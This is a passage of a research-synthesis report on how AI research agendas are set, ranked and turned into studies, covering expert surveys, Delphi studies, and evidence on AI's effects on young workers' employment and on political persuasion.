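- A same-day team ran two AI tools while a third person read all the notes it had, and then compared the results. It produced 12 questions.
- A rubric team had GPT-5 score every submitted question from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as clarity, significance and feasibility. It kept the two best questions on each subject and used the number of groups that had raised similar ideas to break ties.
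- A thesis team asked ChatGPT for statements that research could test, and then for questions that would test them. It ended up with eight theses and 24 questions.
- In the last team, each of the four members took one subject and worked with Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Python scripts or some combination of these. They wrote eight very long questions.

The rubric team's list and the thesis team's list look very different. This table paraphrases the rubric team's two questions on each subject and one question from each of the thesis team's theses.

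| Subject | Rubric team | Thesis team |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | When and how should people stay involved to catch AI's errors? How can all communities get access to AI-enabled education? | How closely does training match the AI skills that employers want? Which partnerships lead to faster adoption of AI training? |
| Health | Which ways of prompting AI do most to reduce bias in health research? How can we protect data and judge whether AI is trustworthy? | How do AI tools for triage or scheduling affect waiting times and completed referrals? Which governance practices go with more data-sharing? |
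| Creativity | How do we avoid deepening inequalities caused by AI? Who owns AI-generated work? | How does the amount of human review affect speed and approval rates? When do policies require a person to sign off AI-generated material? |
| Governance | How do we make automated decisions fair? How do we keep AI governance centred on people at every stage? | What share of the seats on AI oversight bodies does civil society hold? How does the framing of AI rules affect their perceived legitimacy? |

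Both teams used OpenAI models of about the same generation, so the contrast probably comes more from what they asked for than from the software. The thesis team's questions are much easier to study. For example, a researcher could compare waiting times at clinics with and without an AI scheduling tool. But the rubric team selected from questions that the groups had submitted, whereas ChatGPT wrote the thesis team's questions in response to a series of prompts. The thesis team's published list does not show whether anyone at the meeting wanted to know about referrals.

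The rubric didn't guarantee clear questions either. Its criteria included clarity, focus and feasibility, but one of the winning questions was "How do we avoid deepening inequalities caused by AI?" Nobody checked GPT-5's scores against human scores, which the team recommends doing next time.

The lists in the table omit both the pressure to make a profit and AI's environmental harms. The groups had evidently discussed these topics, because the other two teams' questions on health mention them. The rubric team acknowledges that its method favours whatever is easy to measure, and suggests combining it with some reward for novelty and dissent.

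The same-day team had about 30 minutes to prepare slides for the participants. It started before three of the 23 groups had submitted their notes, and nobody noticed at the time. Some people then complained that the summary had missed their discussions, probably because those notes were missing.

Southwell and colleagues found that concerns about transparency, equal access, human oversight and governance recurred across all the subjects. This fits what Sutherland and colleagues expected, that themes are more stable than individual questions. The support is fairly weak, though, because the four teams had the same notes. A proper test would start with different people. An organiser who wants to condense notes with AI could at least have two teams do it separately and publish both lists with the notes.

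### Asking a model instead of a group

Organisers who can use AI to summarise a meeting might wonder whether they need the meeting at all. Garry and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Song and colleagues asked ChatGPT for research priorities on pandemic preparedness. Its list was very similar to the one from a conventional exercise that had taken months, although its priorities were broader.

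A model with access to an exercise's results could repeat them, so Garry and colleagues want future comparisons to restrict it to evidence from before the exercise was published. They also propose a blind test, in which experts would rank a list of priorities and judge whether they were reasonable, without knowing that AI had written them.

Even a model that passed would leave out people whose views are not online, though it can use far more written material than any workshop. It would also skip the discussion, and people who have helped to choose priorities are more likely to act on them. More capable models will not necessarily change that. Garry and colleagues therefore mostly see AI as a supplement that could add questions to the long list at the start, or suggest at the end which priorities matter most to a particular audience. They would consider using AI alone where several conventional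 exercises had recently taken place and people were already involved.

A language model could quickly list the questions that lawyers, economists and computer scientists have already asked about CV screening. It would be less reliable on what rejected applicants want to know, because few of them write about it and many don't know that a model rejected them.

### Who is missing from the room

The four exercises had very different starting points.

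| | Science and policy, 2011 | CHAI workshop and other events, 2023 | Singapore, 2025 | Human Edge, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 52 people chosen for their range of experience | Researchers and practitioners at the events | More than 100 people from 11 countries | 178 people who attended in person |
| Source of the questions | Participants and their colleagues | Conversations | A committee's draft | 23 discussion groups |
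| How they cut the list | Votes and discussion | Three grounds for exclusion | Rounds of comments | Four teams with AI tools |
| Who wrote the result | All 52 participants | 14 authors | The committee and writing coordinators | The four teams |
| Result | 40 questions | 15 proposals | An agenda in three parts | Four lists |

In each case, the choice of whom to invite limited the result, because later votes and edits mostly rearrange the questions the first participants bring. Health researchers report the same limitation. *Modernizing Brain Injury Services in British Columbia*, which covers an exercise on children's brain injuries, describes the resulting priorities as the views of one particular panel, not an objective ranking of needs.

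Even among those invited, some people have more influence than others. According to Garry and colleagues, the most common complaint about priority-setting exercises is that the most powerful person there has too much say. Anonymous voting may help. *Top ten research priorities for Essential Emergency and Critical Care* used it to limit the effect of hierarchy among participants. Voting could not give a say to people who weren't there, and the organisers acknowledge that nurses, health managers, funders, patients and communities were poorly represented.

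*Ethics and health research priority setting*, a literature review, found that guidelines disagree on how widely to invite participants. Some recommend including as many groups as possible, while others are selective and focus on people, such as patients, who might otherwise go unheard. For CV screening, the selective approach seems better. An open invitation would mostly attract researchers, vendors and large employers, whose staff can attend during working hours. Rejected applicants would probably come only if someone looked for them and paid for their time.

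The three AI exercises relied on researchers, professionals, officials and civil society organisations. None describes recruiting people because an AI system had affected their lives. The 2026 Singapore agenda acknowledges this, and notes that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI and have no part in the conversation. It could still affect many of them, for example when an employer uses it to screen their job applications.

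Affected people need more than an invitation to contribute. *Global Insights on the Involvement of Ethnic Minority Populations*, a review of involvement exercises in health and social care, found that no study met every item on a checklist of good practice. Community advisory boards and activities designed around participants' cultures were among the approaches that helped people participate. An organiser who invites two rejected applicants to a conference of computer scientists, with no preparation, will probably learn little from them.

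Since a different group would produce a different list, people need some other reason to accept the result. *A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level* argues that people with different values will never fully agree on which priorities are right, so organisers should concentrate on making the process fair. It distinguishes legitimacy, which is about who has the moral authority to set priorities, from fairness, which is about whether others have enough reason to accept the decisions. The Singapore committee might be well qualified to choose technical projects but lack the authority to decide what a country's schools or courts need from AI research.

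### Questions too broad to study

Mark Tomlinson, a co-author of that review, and colleagues examined exercises in eight countries. Garry and colleagues report that the priorities were often too vague, naming a broad category of disease when researchers needed a specific question. Agendas on AI have the same weakness. "How do we avoid deepening inequalities caused by AI?" could lead to a study of school software, wages or medical data, so two funders who adopted it might support unrelated projects.

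Large groups tend to favour broad questions because everyone can see their own concern in them. The small groups at Sutherland's workshop had a better chance of avoiding this because they could rewrite a question together before voting on it. Even so, one of the final 40 questions was how to describe and communicate risks and uncertainties effectively, which could occupy a whole research field.

A chair can draw out narrower questions by asking what finding would count as an answer. For the question about inequality, someone might suggest comparing how many applicants over 50 got interviews before and after an employer began screening CVs with a model. That comparison leaves out much of the broad question, so it makes sense to keep the broad question as a heading and collect several narrow ones under it.

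Near-duplicate questions also need attention before voting. The brain-injury panel's third and fourth priorities were closely related, and its organisers point out that such pairs can both split the scores for one idea and make it look as though several independent priorities support it.

### What consensus leaves out

Suppose half of a workshop wants to ask whether employers should screen CVs with a model at all, and the other half works for companies that sell such models. They may well compromise on "How can employers screen CVs fairly with a model?" Everyone can accept this question, but it assumes that employers should use a model, which is what the first half wanted to ask about.

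Each of these procedures could exclude a question because it was divisive. The Singapore organisers looked for broad consensus, which gives any sizeable group of objectors something close to a veto. Curtis and colleagues dropped ideas with minimal support, and Sutherland's participants settled disagreements by majority vote. It is hard to say how often divisive questions were lost this way, because none of these accounts gives a reason for each omission. The conclusion of the 2026 Singapore agenda mentions that contributors disagreed about how to prioritise its research objectives, but gives no details.

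A group may be right to drop a divisive question if it is badly worded or if no evidence could help answer it. Otherwise the disagreement is useful information, since people who already agree have less need for a study. One of Sutherland's 40 questions is whether building consensus affects policy differently from showing a lack of it.

Tomlinson and colleagues also found that the exercises they reviewed gave outsiders no way to contest the results. An organiser could partly address both problems by publishing the contested questions in a separate list, with the arguments on each side, and inviting people who were not at the meeting to respond before the final version comes out.

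## Ranking the questions

Old agendas and a workshop can easily yield two hundred questions, far more than anyone can fund. To put them in order, organisers need criteria and a way to combine many people's judgements. Three criteria are common:

- Importance is how much good an answer would do, for example by reducing a harm.
- Tractability is how much progress researchers could make with a given amount of money and time.
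- Neglectedness is how little work other people are doing on the question. The first few studies usually teach more than the fiftieth, so money tends to go further on a neglected question.

The criteria can conflict. Whether CV-screening models favour men is important and fairly easy to test, but many researchers already study bias in hiring. Whether rejected applicants give up looking for work may be just as important and more neglected, but it is harder to study because researchers would have to find people who have left the labour market.

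### Voting, scoring and Delphi rounds

The simplest way to combine judgements is a vote in which each participant picks a few favourites. Voting is quick and forces people to choose, and workshops such as Sutherland's add discussion. But the totals don't show whether a question won because it matters or because it looks easy.

With scoring, participants rate each question separately on each criterion. Organisers can divide a long list among people who know different parts of it, and readers can give the criteria different weights later. However, participants can give top marks to everything in their own field.

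A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants see the group's answers without names attached and may then revise their own. This lets people learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior, but it takes longer and some people drop out.

### The 2025 survey and its promise score

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ranked technical research using scores. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides AI reliability and security research into 105 topics, based largely on the agenda by Anwar and colleagues. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 answered. Respondents chose the areas they knew, so each topic received about five assessments.

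For each topic, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- Importance: solving the topic's core problems and applying the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact".
- Tractability: "an additional targeted investment of approximately $10 million over the next two years" would bring "significant, measurable advancements" on the topic's underlying problems.

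The promise score is the mean importance rating multiplied by the mean tractability rating, so the maximum is 25. Multiplication favours topics that score reasonably well on both. Two ratings of 4 give 16, while a 5 and a 2 give 10.

| Rank | Topic | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
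| 2 | Tests of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or recognise their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

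The top topic ranks first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the mean rating would have been 4.33 and the promise score about 18.4, which would have put the topic sixth.

Sixteen people rated the importance of finding hidden abilities. If one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, the topic's score would have fallen from 18.59 to 18.06, and its rank from sixth to joint eighth. More raters make a score steadier, but when scores are this close together, one person's answer can still change a topic's rank.

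The rankings at the bottom of the list are no more reliable. The last three topics all concern the general theory of deep learning, and each had only three raters, quite possibly the same three people. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly advise readers to treat the results as directional.

Even with more raters, the importance scale would measure how strongly people agree, not how much harm the research would prevent. Someone could give a 5 both to work that prevents accidents that would kill a few hundred people and to work that prevents extinction.

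The survey also had no scale for neglectedness. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless describe tests of dangerous capabilities as underfunded relative to their importance. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of funding for talented researchers was the main bottleneck, which is thin evidence for that claim.

### How the survey treats social questions

O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and sociotechnical factors to keep the survey to one kind of work, and suggested that future surveys could cover them. A funder therefore cannot use the ranking to decide whether a study of recruiters is more or less valuable than a new test of hacking ability.

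The survey included some topics with a social side, but most of them are missing from the results. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 topics that had fewer than three ratings on either scale, including how to limit the concentration of power in AI and everything else under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Among respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy or governance. These respondents may have been unfamiliar with the dropped topics, so the omission does not mean that experts thought them unimportant.

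Adding sociotechnical topics to the same survey would not be enough, because its tractability scale favours quick projects. Suppose researchers want to know whether a legal right to appeal against automated rejections leads to fairer hiring. A legislature might take two years to pass the law and employers another year to comply. Researchers would then need several years of hiring data. An extra $10 million would not speed up most of this.

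An expert might reasonably give this question 5 for importance and 2 for tractability. Its promise score of 10 would put it below 63 of the 76 topics that O'Brien and colleagues ranked. An experiment on the wording of rejection letters might get 3 for importance and 5 for tractability, and its score of 15 would tie with 28th place. The experiment would rank much higher even if everyone thought the right of appeal was more important.

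Some technical topics had the same problem. Controlling access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and came 44th. O'Brien and colleagues listed such topics separately and suggested that they need larger programmes lasting several years. Respondents to a sociotechnical survey could also rate tractability twice, perhaps assuming a budget of $10 million over two years and then $50 million over ten. Another option is to split a slow question into stages. For example, researchers could start by recording who gets interviews before an appeals law takes effect, which is feasible within two years but impossible once the law is in force.

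An earlier study may have put laws at a similar disadvantage. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, asked experts to rate 52 possible measures for desirability, feasibility and probability of happening. They averaged the three ratings and let experts choose priorities from the top 15, which included open letters and education campaigns but no legislation. Averaging can lower a measure's rank because experts think it unlikely, even if they strongly want it. It is safer to publish the ratings separately and let funders decide how much weight to give each.

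Stahl and colleagues also came closer to measuring neglect by asking experts to rate the "attention" each ethical issue attracts, meaning how likely it was to stir public debate. Experts generally rated issues higher for significance than for attention, with job losses a notable exception. But people may constantly debate an issue that few researchers study, so an agenda would need a separate count of studies or grants.

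### The 2026 Delphi study

A larger exercise led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland did include social and economic harms. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

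Experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm that each risk could cause in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

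| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Two of these five risks are structural. "Competitive dynamics" is the risk that companies or countries racing each other will release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" is the risk that AI will concentrate wealth and control in a few organisations. Saeri and colleagues argue that safeguards built into models cannot resolve the economic and political dynamics behind such risks, and that these dynamics must be addressed through competition policy, labour protection and governance. If they are right, research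 limited to models will miss much of what these experts fear.

Mean severity doesn't show how widely the possible outcomes vary. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm, which for physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, has a mean severity of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm, though most people would worry about it far more.

The order also depends on the method. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by power centralisation (24%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22%). Competitive dynamics dropped out of the top five. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but 20th by severity, perhaps because experts care about aspects of it that the severity scale does not capture.

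The experts also judged who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. For instance, a job applicant harmed by an AI system's decision to reject them can do little to prevent it.

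Such a split is normal in other industries. Airline passengers also depend on engineers and regulators, but aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that give those people reasons to act. Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI new or missing. Social research can examine which rules would give developers similar reasons.

### From a risk to a research question

A funder could not decide which studies to pay for from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one. Research may be unable to reduce the biggest risk, or people may already know what to do about it but lack a reason to do it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk is or which remedies would work.

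The difference between the study's two scenarios is a weak basis for ranking research questions. With mitigations, experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and 7 for power centralisation. The study described the mitigations so briefly that experts may have imagined different policies, and higher estimates had more room to fall. The drop also reflects what people could do with present knowledge, whereas a research funder needs to know what new knowledge would add.

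The missing step is to write specific questions under each risk and estimate what their answers would change. This example uses invented numbers for two questions, one about a large risk and one about a smaller one.

| | Question about a large risk | Question about a smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from the risk, in arbitrary units | 100 | 20 |
| Share of the harm that acting on the answer would prevent | 2% | 10% |
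| Chance that the study finds an answer and somebody acts on it | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that nobody else would have answered it soon | 50% | 90% |
| Expected harm prevented | 0.10 | 0.72 |

The bottom row is the product of the other four. The second question is about seven times as valuable, although its risk is only a fifth as large. Dividing by the cost of each study would give the value per dollar. Nobody can estimate such numbers accurately for real questions, but writing them down shows which assumption the choice depends on. Here a funder might find that the case for the second study depends entirely on a regulator's promise to use the results.

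Health researchers have a less demanding way to take this step. The CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, ranks proposed studies instead of diseases. As *Ideometrics* describes it, experts propose research ideas, organisers merge the duplicates, and the experts then score each idea on a small set of criteria. Possible criteria include:

- whether research could answer the question
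- whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment that health services could deliver and afford
- how much of the existing disease burden it could remove
- whether its effects would be fair

Most of these criteria apply to AI. For the right to appeal, experts could judge whether a study could separate the law's effect from other changes in hiring, whether employers would comply, how many unfair rejections the law would correct, and whether it would help applicants who can't afford a lawyer. Disease burden is the hardest criterion to adapt because many harms from AI have no statistics comparable to health researchers' records of deaths and illness. The Delphi study's severity estimates could fill part of that gap.

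### Can we trust the experts?

People who answer a survey about AI risks may be more worried about those risks than people who ignore the survey. In forecasting research that Saeri and colleagues cite, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters did. Saeri and colleagues reply that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart.

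If worried experts inflate their estimates, the order of the ranking still holds only if each field exaggerates by about the same amount. In both AI studies people rated their own areas, so a field with unusually anxious or ambitious members could rise up the list. In the 2025 survey, 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one topic both important and tractable, but this is weaker evidence if many of them were rating their own work.

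Reviewers of health rankings often suspect that another group of experts would produce a different ranking, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew samples of 15 to 90 people from a pool of 91 scorers to check how stable the group's opinion was. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, the exercise that Song and colleagues compared with ChatGPT's list, reports that opinions converge considerably once 40 or more experts take part.

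By that rough standard, the Delphi study had enough raters for every risk except environmental harm, which had 34. No topic in the 2025 survey had more than 16 raters. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts share a blind spot. Repeatedly sampling one pool also cannot reveal the views of people outside it, such as applicants whom a model has rejected.

Another objection is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. In the later Delphi rounds, participants saw the group's ratings and comments, and the survey filled in their own previous answers. Filling in the answers saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged, and seeing the group's ratings may have moved some people towards the majority without a good reason. Rudan (2016), the fourth paper in the same CHNRI series, lists independence, meaning that participants do not influence one another,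 among the conditions for a useful collective opinion.

Supporters of Delphi studies reply that people sometimes disagree only because they read a definition differently, and that comments can clear this up. Seeing other answers does not guarantee agreement, however. Stahl and colleagues expected their three-round Delphi study to produce a consensus, and it did not. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers asked different questions in each round, so nobody revised an earlier rating. Organisers can keep the benefits of both methods by collecting independent scores first and publishing them next to the final ones. Readers can then see which scores changed and whether the comments justify the changes.

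The most serious problem is false precision. The five highest severity scores in the 2026 study lie between 3.44 and 3.49, a difference too small to guide a decision. The 95% interval for the estimate of catastrophe from power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8% and overlaps with those of the other four risks. The estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. After a pilot, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion, and they note that small changes of this kind could move a risk above or below 10%.

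Funders still have to choose, and an open ranking is easier to challenge than one official's private judgement. They can avoid most of the false precision by using groups instead of exact ranks, as Stahl and colleagues did when they found many of their items were less than 0.15 points apart. A funder might develop the top group into studies and drop each item in the bottom group unless somebody makes a good case for it.

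Questions on which experts disagree deserve a separate discussion, whatever their rank. Work on AI designs whose safety people can verify ranked 45th in the 2025 survey, with unremarkable averages of 3.92 and 3.33. But its 12 raters disagreed more than the raters of any other topic, so some probably thought it excellent and others nearly useless. A funder would learn more from asking them why they disagreed than from the topic's rank.

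## Turning a question into a study: jobs, persuasion and reliance

To study a broad question such as "How will AI change jobs?", researchers have to choose which workers to follow, what to count, and which comparison best suggests what would have happened without AI. They also have to decide how much of the real world to include.

### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, sort safety tests into three layers, each of which takes in more of a model's surroundings. The team, all at Google DeepMind, uses misinformation as an example:

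- Capability tests examine the model alone. How often does it make false statements?
- Human interaction tests examine what happens when somebody uses the model. Do people believe the false statements, and does it help to label the text as AI-generated?
- Systemic impact tests examine effects on society, the economy or the environment. Do people lose trust in the news as more of it comes from AI?

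For a CV-screening model, a capability test might compare the scores of equally qualified men and women. A human interaction test might check how often recruiters overrule the scores. A systemic test might check whether many employers reject the same applicants because they bought the same product.

Researchers can work on all three layers at once. In each, they choose a harm, find an observable proxy for it, measure that proxy, and judge whether the result is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues stress that these choices involve values as well as technique, starting with which harm to look for.

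Most existing evaluations test only the model. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report that 85.6% of the evaluations their team had collected by October 2023 tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. This is probably partly because ChatGPT was less than a year old, and effects on a labour market take longer than that to appear. The collection also contained only evaluations that the team and its reviewers knew about.

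Later reviews leave it unclear whether the balance has changed. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, again found that most tests focused on the model, but several of these researchers had also worked on the earlier review. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports developers released with their models and 248 later sources. They left out wider effects on people and society because these depend on where people use the model. Even on matters closer to the model, developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining.

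Computer scientists don't often study people. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites a count showing that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences from 2021 to 2023 involved human data.

Some large studies have since examined the outer layers. The table shows how researchers narrowed three broad questions. The broad versions paraphrase the UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* and, for jobs, the agenda Anthropic (2026) published for its own institute.

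| Topic | Broad question | Narrower question | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | How will AI change employment? | Has employment of people aged 22 to 25 grown more slowly in occupations where AI can do more of the work? | Monthly headcount |
| Persuasion | Could AI manipulate public opinion? | How far does one conversation with AI shift agreement with a policy? | Ratings from 0 to 100 |
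| Reliance | How can we monitor reliance on AI? | Who becomes lonelier or more dependent during four weeks of chatbot use? | Questionnaire scores |

### Jobs: young workers in exposed occupations

AI may replace some workers while helping others, so total employment is a poor guide to who gains or loses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) therefore looks at workers by age and occupation, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The newest version (2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, up to June 2026.

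The economists measured exposure, meaning how far AI could affect the tasks in an occupation, using published ratings of how suitable each task is for a language model. They ranked occupations by these ratings, divided them into five groups, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Workers in the payroll sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
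|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three less exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there were later 110 in the less exposed occupations and 89 in the more exposed ones, so about half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

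The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and the November version reported 16%. Both used a method that adjusts for events at each firm, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 19%, which comes from a simpler measure. On that simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points, rather than the 6 found by subtracting 13% from 19%.

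The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to leave their jobs than before. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude to automate tasks, and it showed no such pattern in occupations where people mostly used Claude to support their own work.

Researchers needed payroll data to discover that employers had cut back on younger software developers but kept older ones. A test of the model could not have revealed this. The exposure ratings are close to a capability test, and they are the same for a developer aged 23 as for one aged 45.

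### Is AI the cause?

The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) think AI arrived too late to be the main cause. For *Looking for the Ladder*, they analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements and found that those for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, over six months before ChatGPT came out. The Federal Reserve had just begun to raise interest rates, which tends to hurt hiring in industries such as technology and finance. Nearly half of the fall in the number of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI began selling a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

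They also point out that a hiring freeze automatically shrinks the youngest age group. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65. If nobody joins or leaves for a year, everyone is a year older and nobody is 22, so the number aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300. Older groups stay the same size because younger workers age into them. An economist who saw only these totals might conclude that something had affected young workers in particular, even though the freeze applied to everyone.

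Brynjolfsson and colleagues address much of this. The gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. It barely changed when they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, though their measure relies on data from before 2020 and may not suit office work. A similar gap also appeared in jobs that don't require a degree, where ageing should matter less because more people start before 22.

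When the economists adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The adjustment might remove the effect of another cause, such as the pandemic's damage to education, but it might also remove part of AI's own effect, because language models are good at the sort of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

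The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percentage points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Its records are more detailed and more recent than the survey's, but the national effect may well be smaller than 19%.

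Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite a Danish study that compared workplaces that adopted AI with those that did not. Early-career employment fell in Denmark too, but adoption did not explain the fall.

### The newest evidence from Europe

In November 2026 the ifo Institute, a German research centre, reported that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 14% since mid-2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations rose by 1.8%. Across the EU, with data up to the end of 2024, ifo found no clear harm to youth employment but some signs of weaker hiring where AI can automate tasks, according to ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026).

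Eurofound, an EU agency, concluded in September that the evidence did not confirm a disproportionate effect of AI on young people. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports the agency's figures. The share of workers aged 15 to 29 who were new hires fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025. For those aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2% to 8.9%, a slightly larger relative drop. In occupations that use AI heavily, hiring slowed by similar proportions in both age groups.

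Findings from France look more like those from the United States. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, while terminations also declined. Firms that reported using AI intensively had not changed their total employment significantly more than other firms.

These results do not necessarily contradict each other. Eurofound used a wider age band, and in the American data the gap is already much smaller for workers aged 26 to 30. Eurofound also grouped occupations by how much people actually use AI, whereas ifo grouped them by what AI could do. Such choices can affect whether a study finds an effect, so researchers should fix the age group and the measure of exposure before they look at the data, and also report the results for the alternatives.

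### Why layoff announcements are a poor measure

Adding up the layoffs that companies attribute to AI would be simpler, but the total could easily be too low. In the American and French data, the change came through hiring, and layoff announcements do not include graduates who never receive an offer.

The count could also be too high. A company that hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, may attribute job cuts to AI because that makes it look efficient. Even an honest manager can't know how many of those people would have lost their jobs without AI. The count also leaves out any jobs that AI creates, so it would not measure the net effect even if every company's explanation were true.

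Layoffs are still worth studying. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that graduates in AI-exposed work in California were laid off at higher rates. But researchers learn more from comparing exposed and less exposed workers than from the reasons employers give for layoffs.

### What stays open about jobs

Nobody has isolated AI's share of the gap. Researchers could next compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but adopters differ in other ways. For example, they may be growing faster or already have younger staff. A large employer could help by introducing a tool at randomly chosen branches first and letting researchers compare how many juniors each branch hires. This would provide good evidence about that employer, but it wouldn't show what happens when competitors adopt the same tool or when people the employer didn't hire find work elsewhere.

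Researchers will need years to find out where experienced workers will come from if employers train fewer beginners, but they can record hiring and training now. Clemens Fuest, ifo's president, warned that Europe could end up with unemployment and a shortage of skilled staff at the same time.

### Persuasion: large conversation experiments

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can assign people to conversations at random. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Several of these researchers worked at the AI Security Institute, so the institute helped carry out its own research agenda.

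Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference in average final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

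A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word written message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The experiments also varied the models and their instructions, to find out what makes AI persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
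| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments added little to their persuasiveness, though many people had expected it to be the main danger. Picking among draft replies made a small model that could run on a laptop roughly as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. A safety policy that covers only the largest models would therefore miss some persuasive ones.

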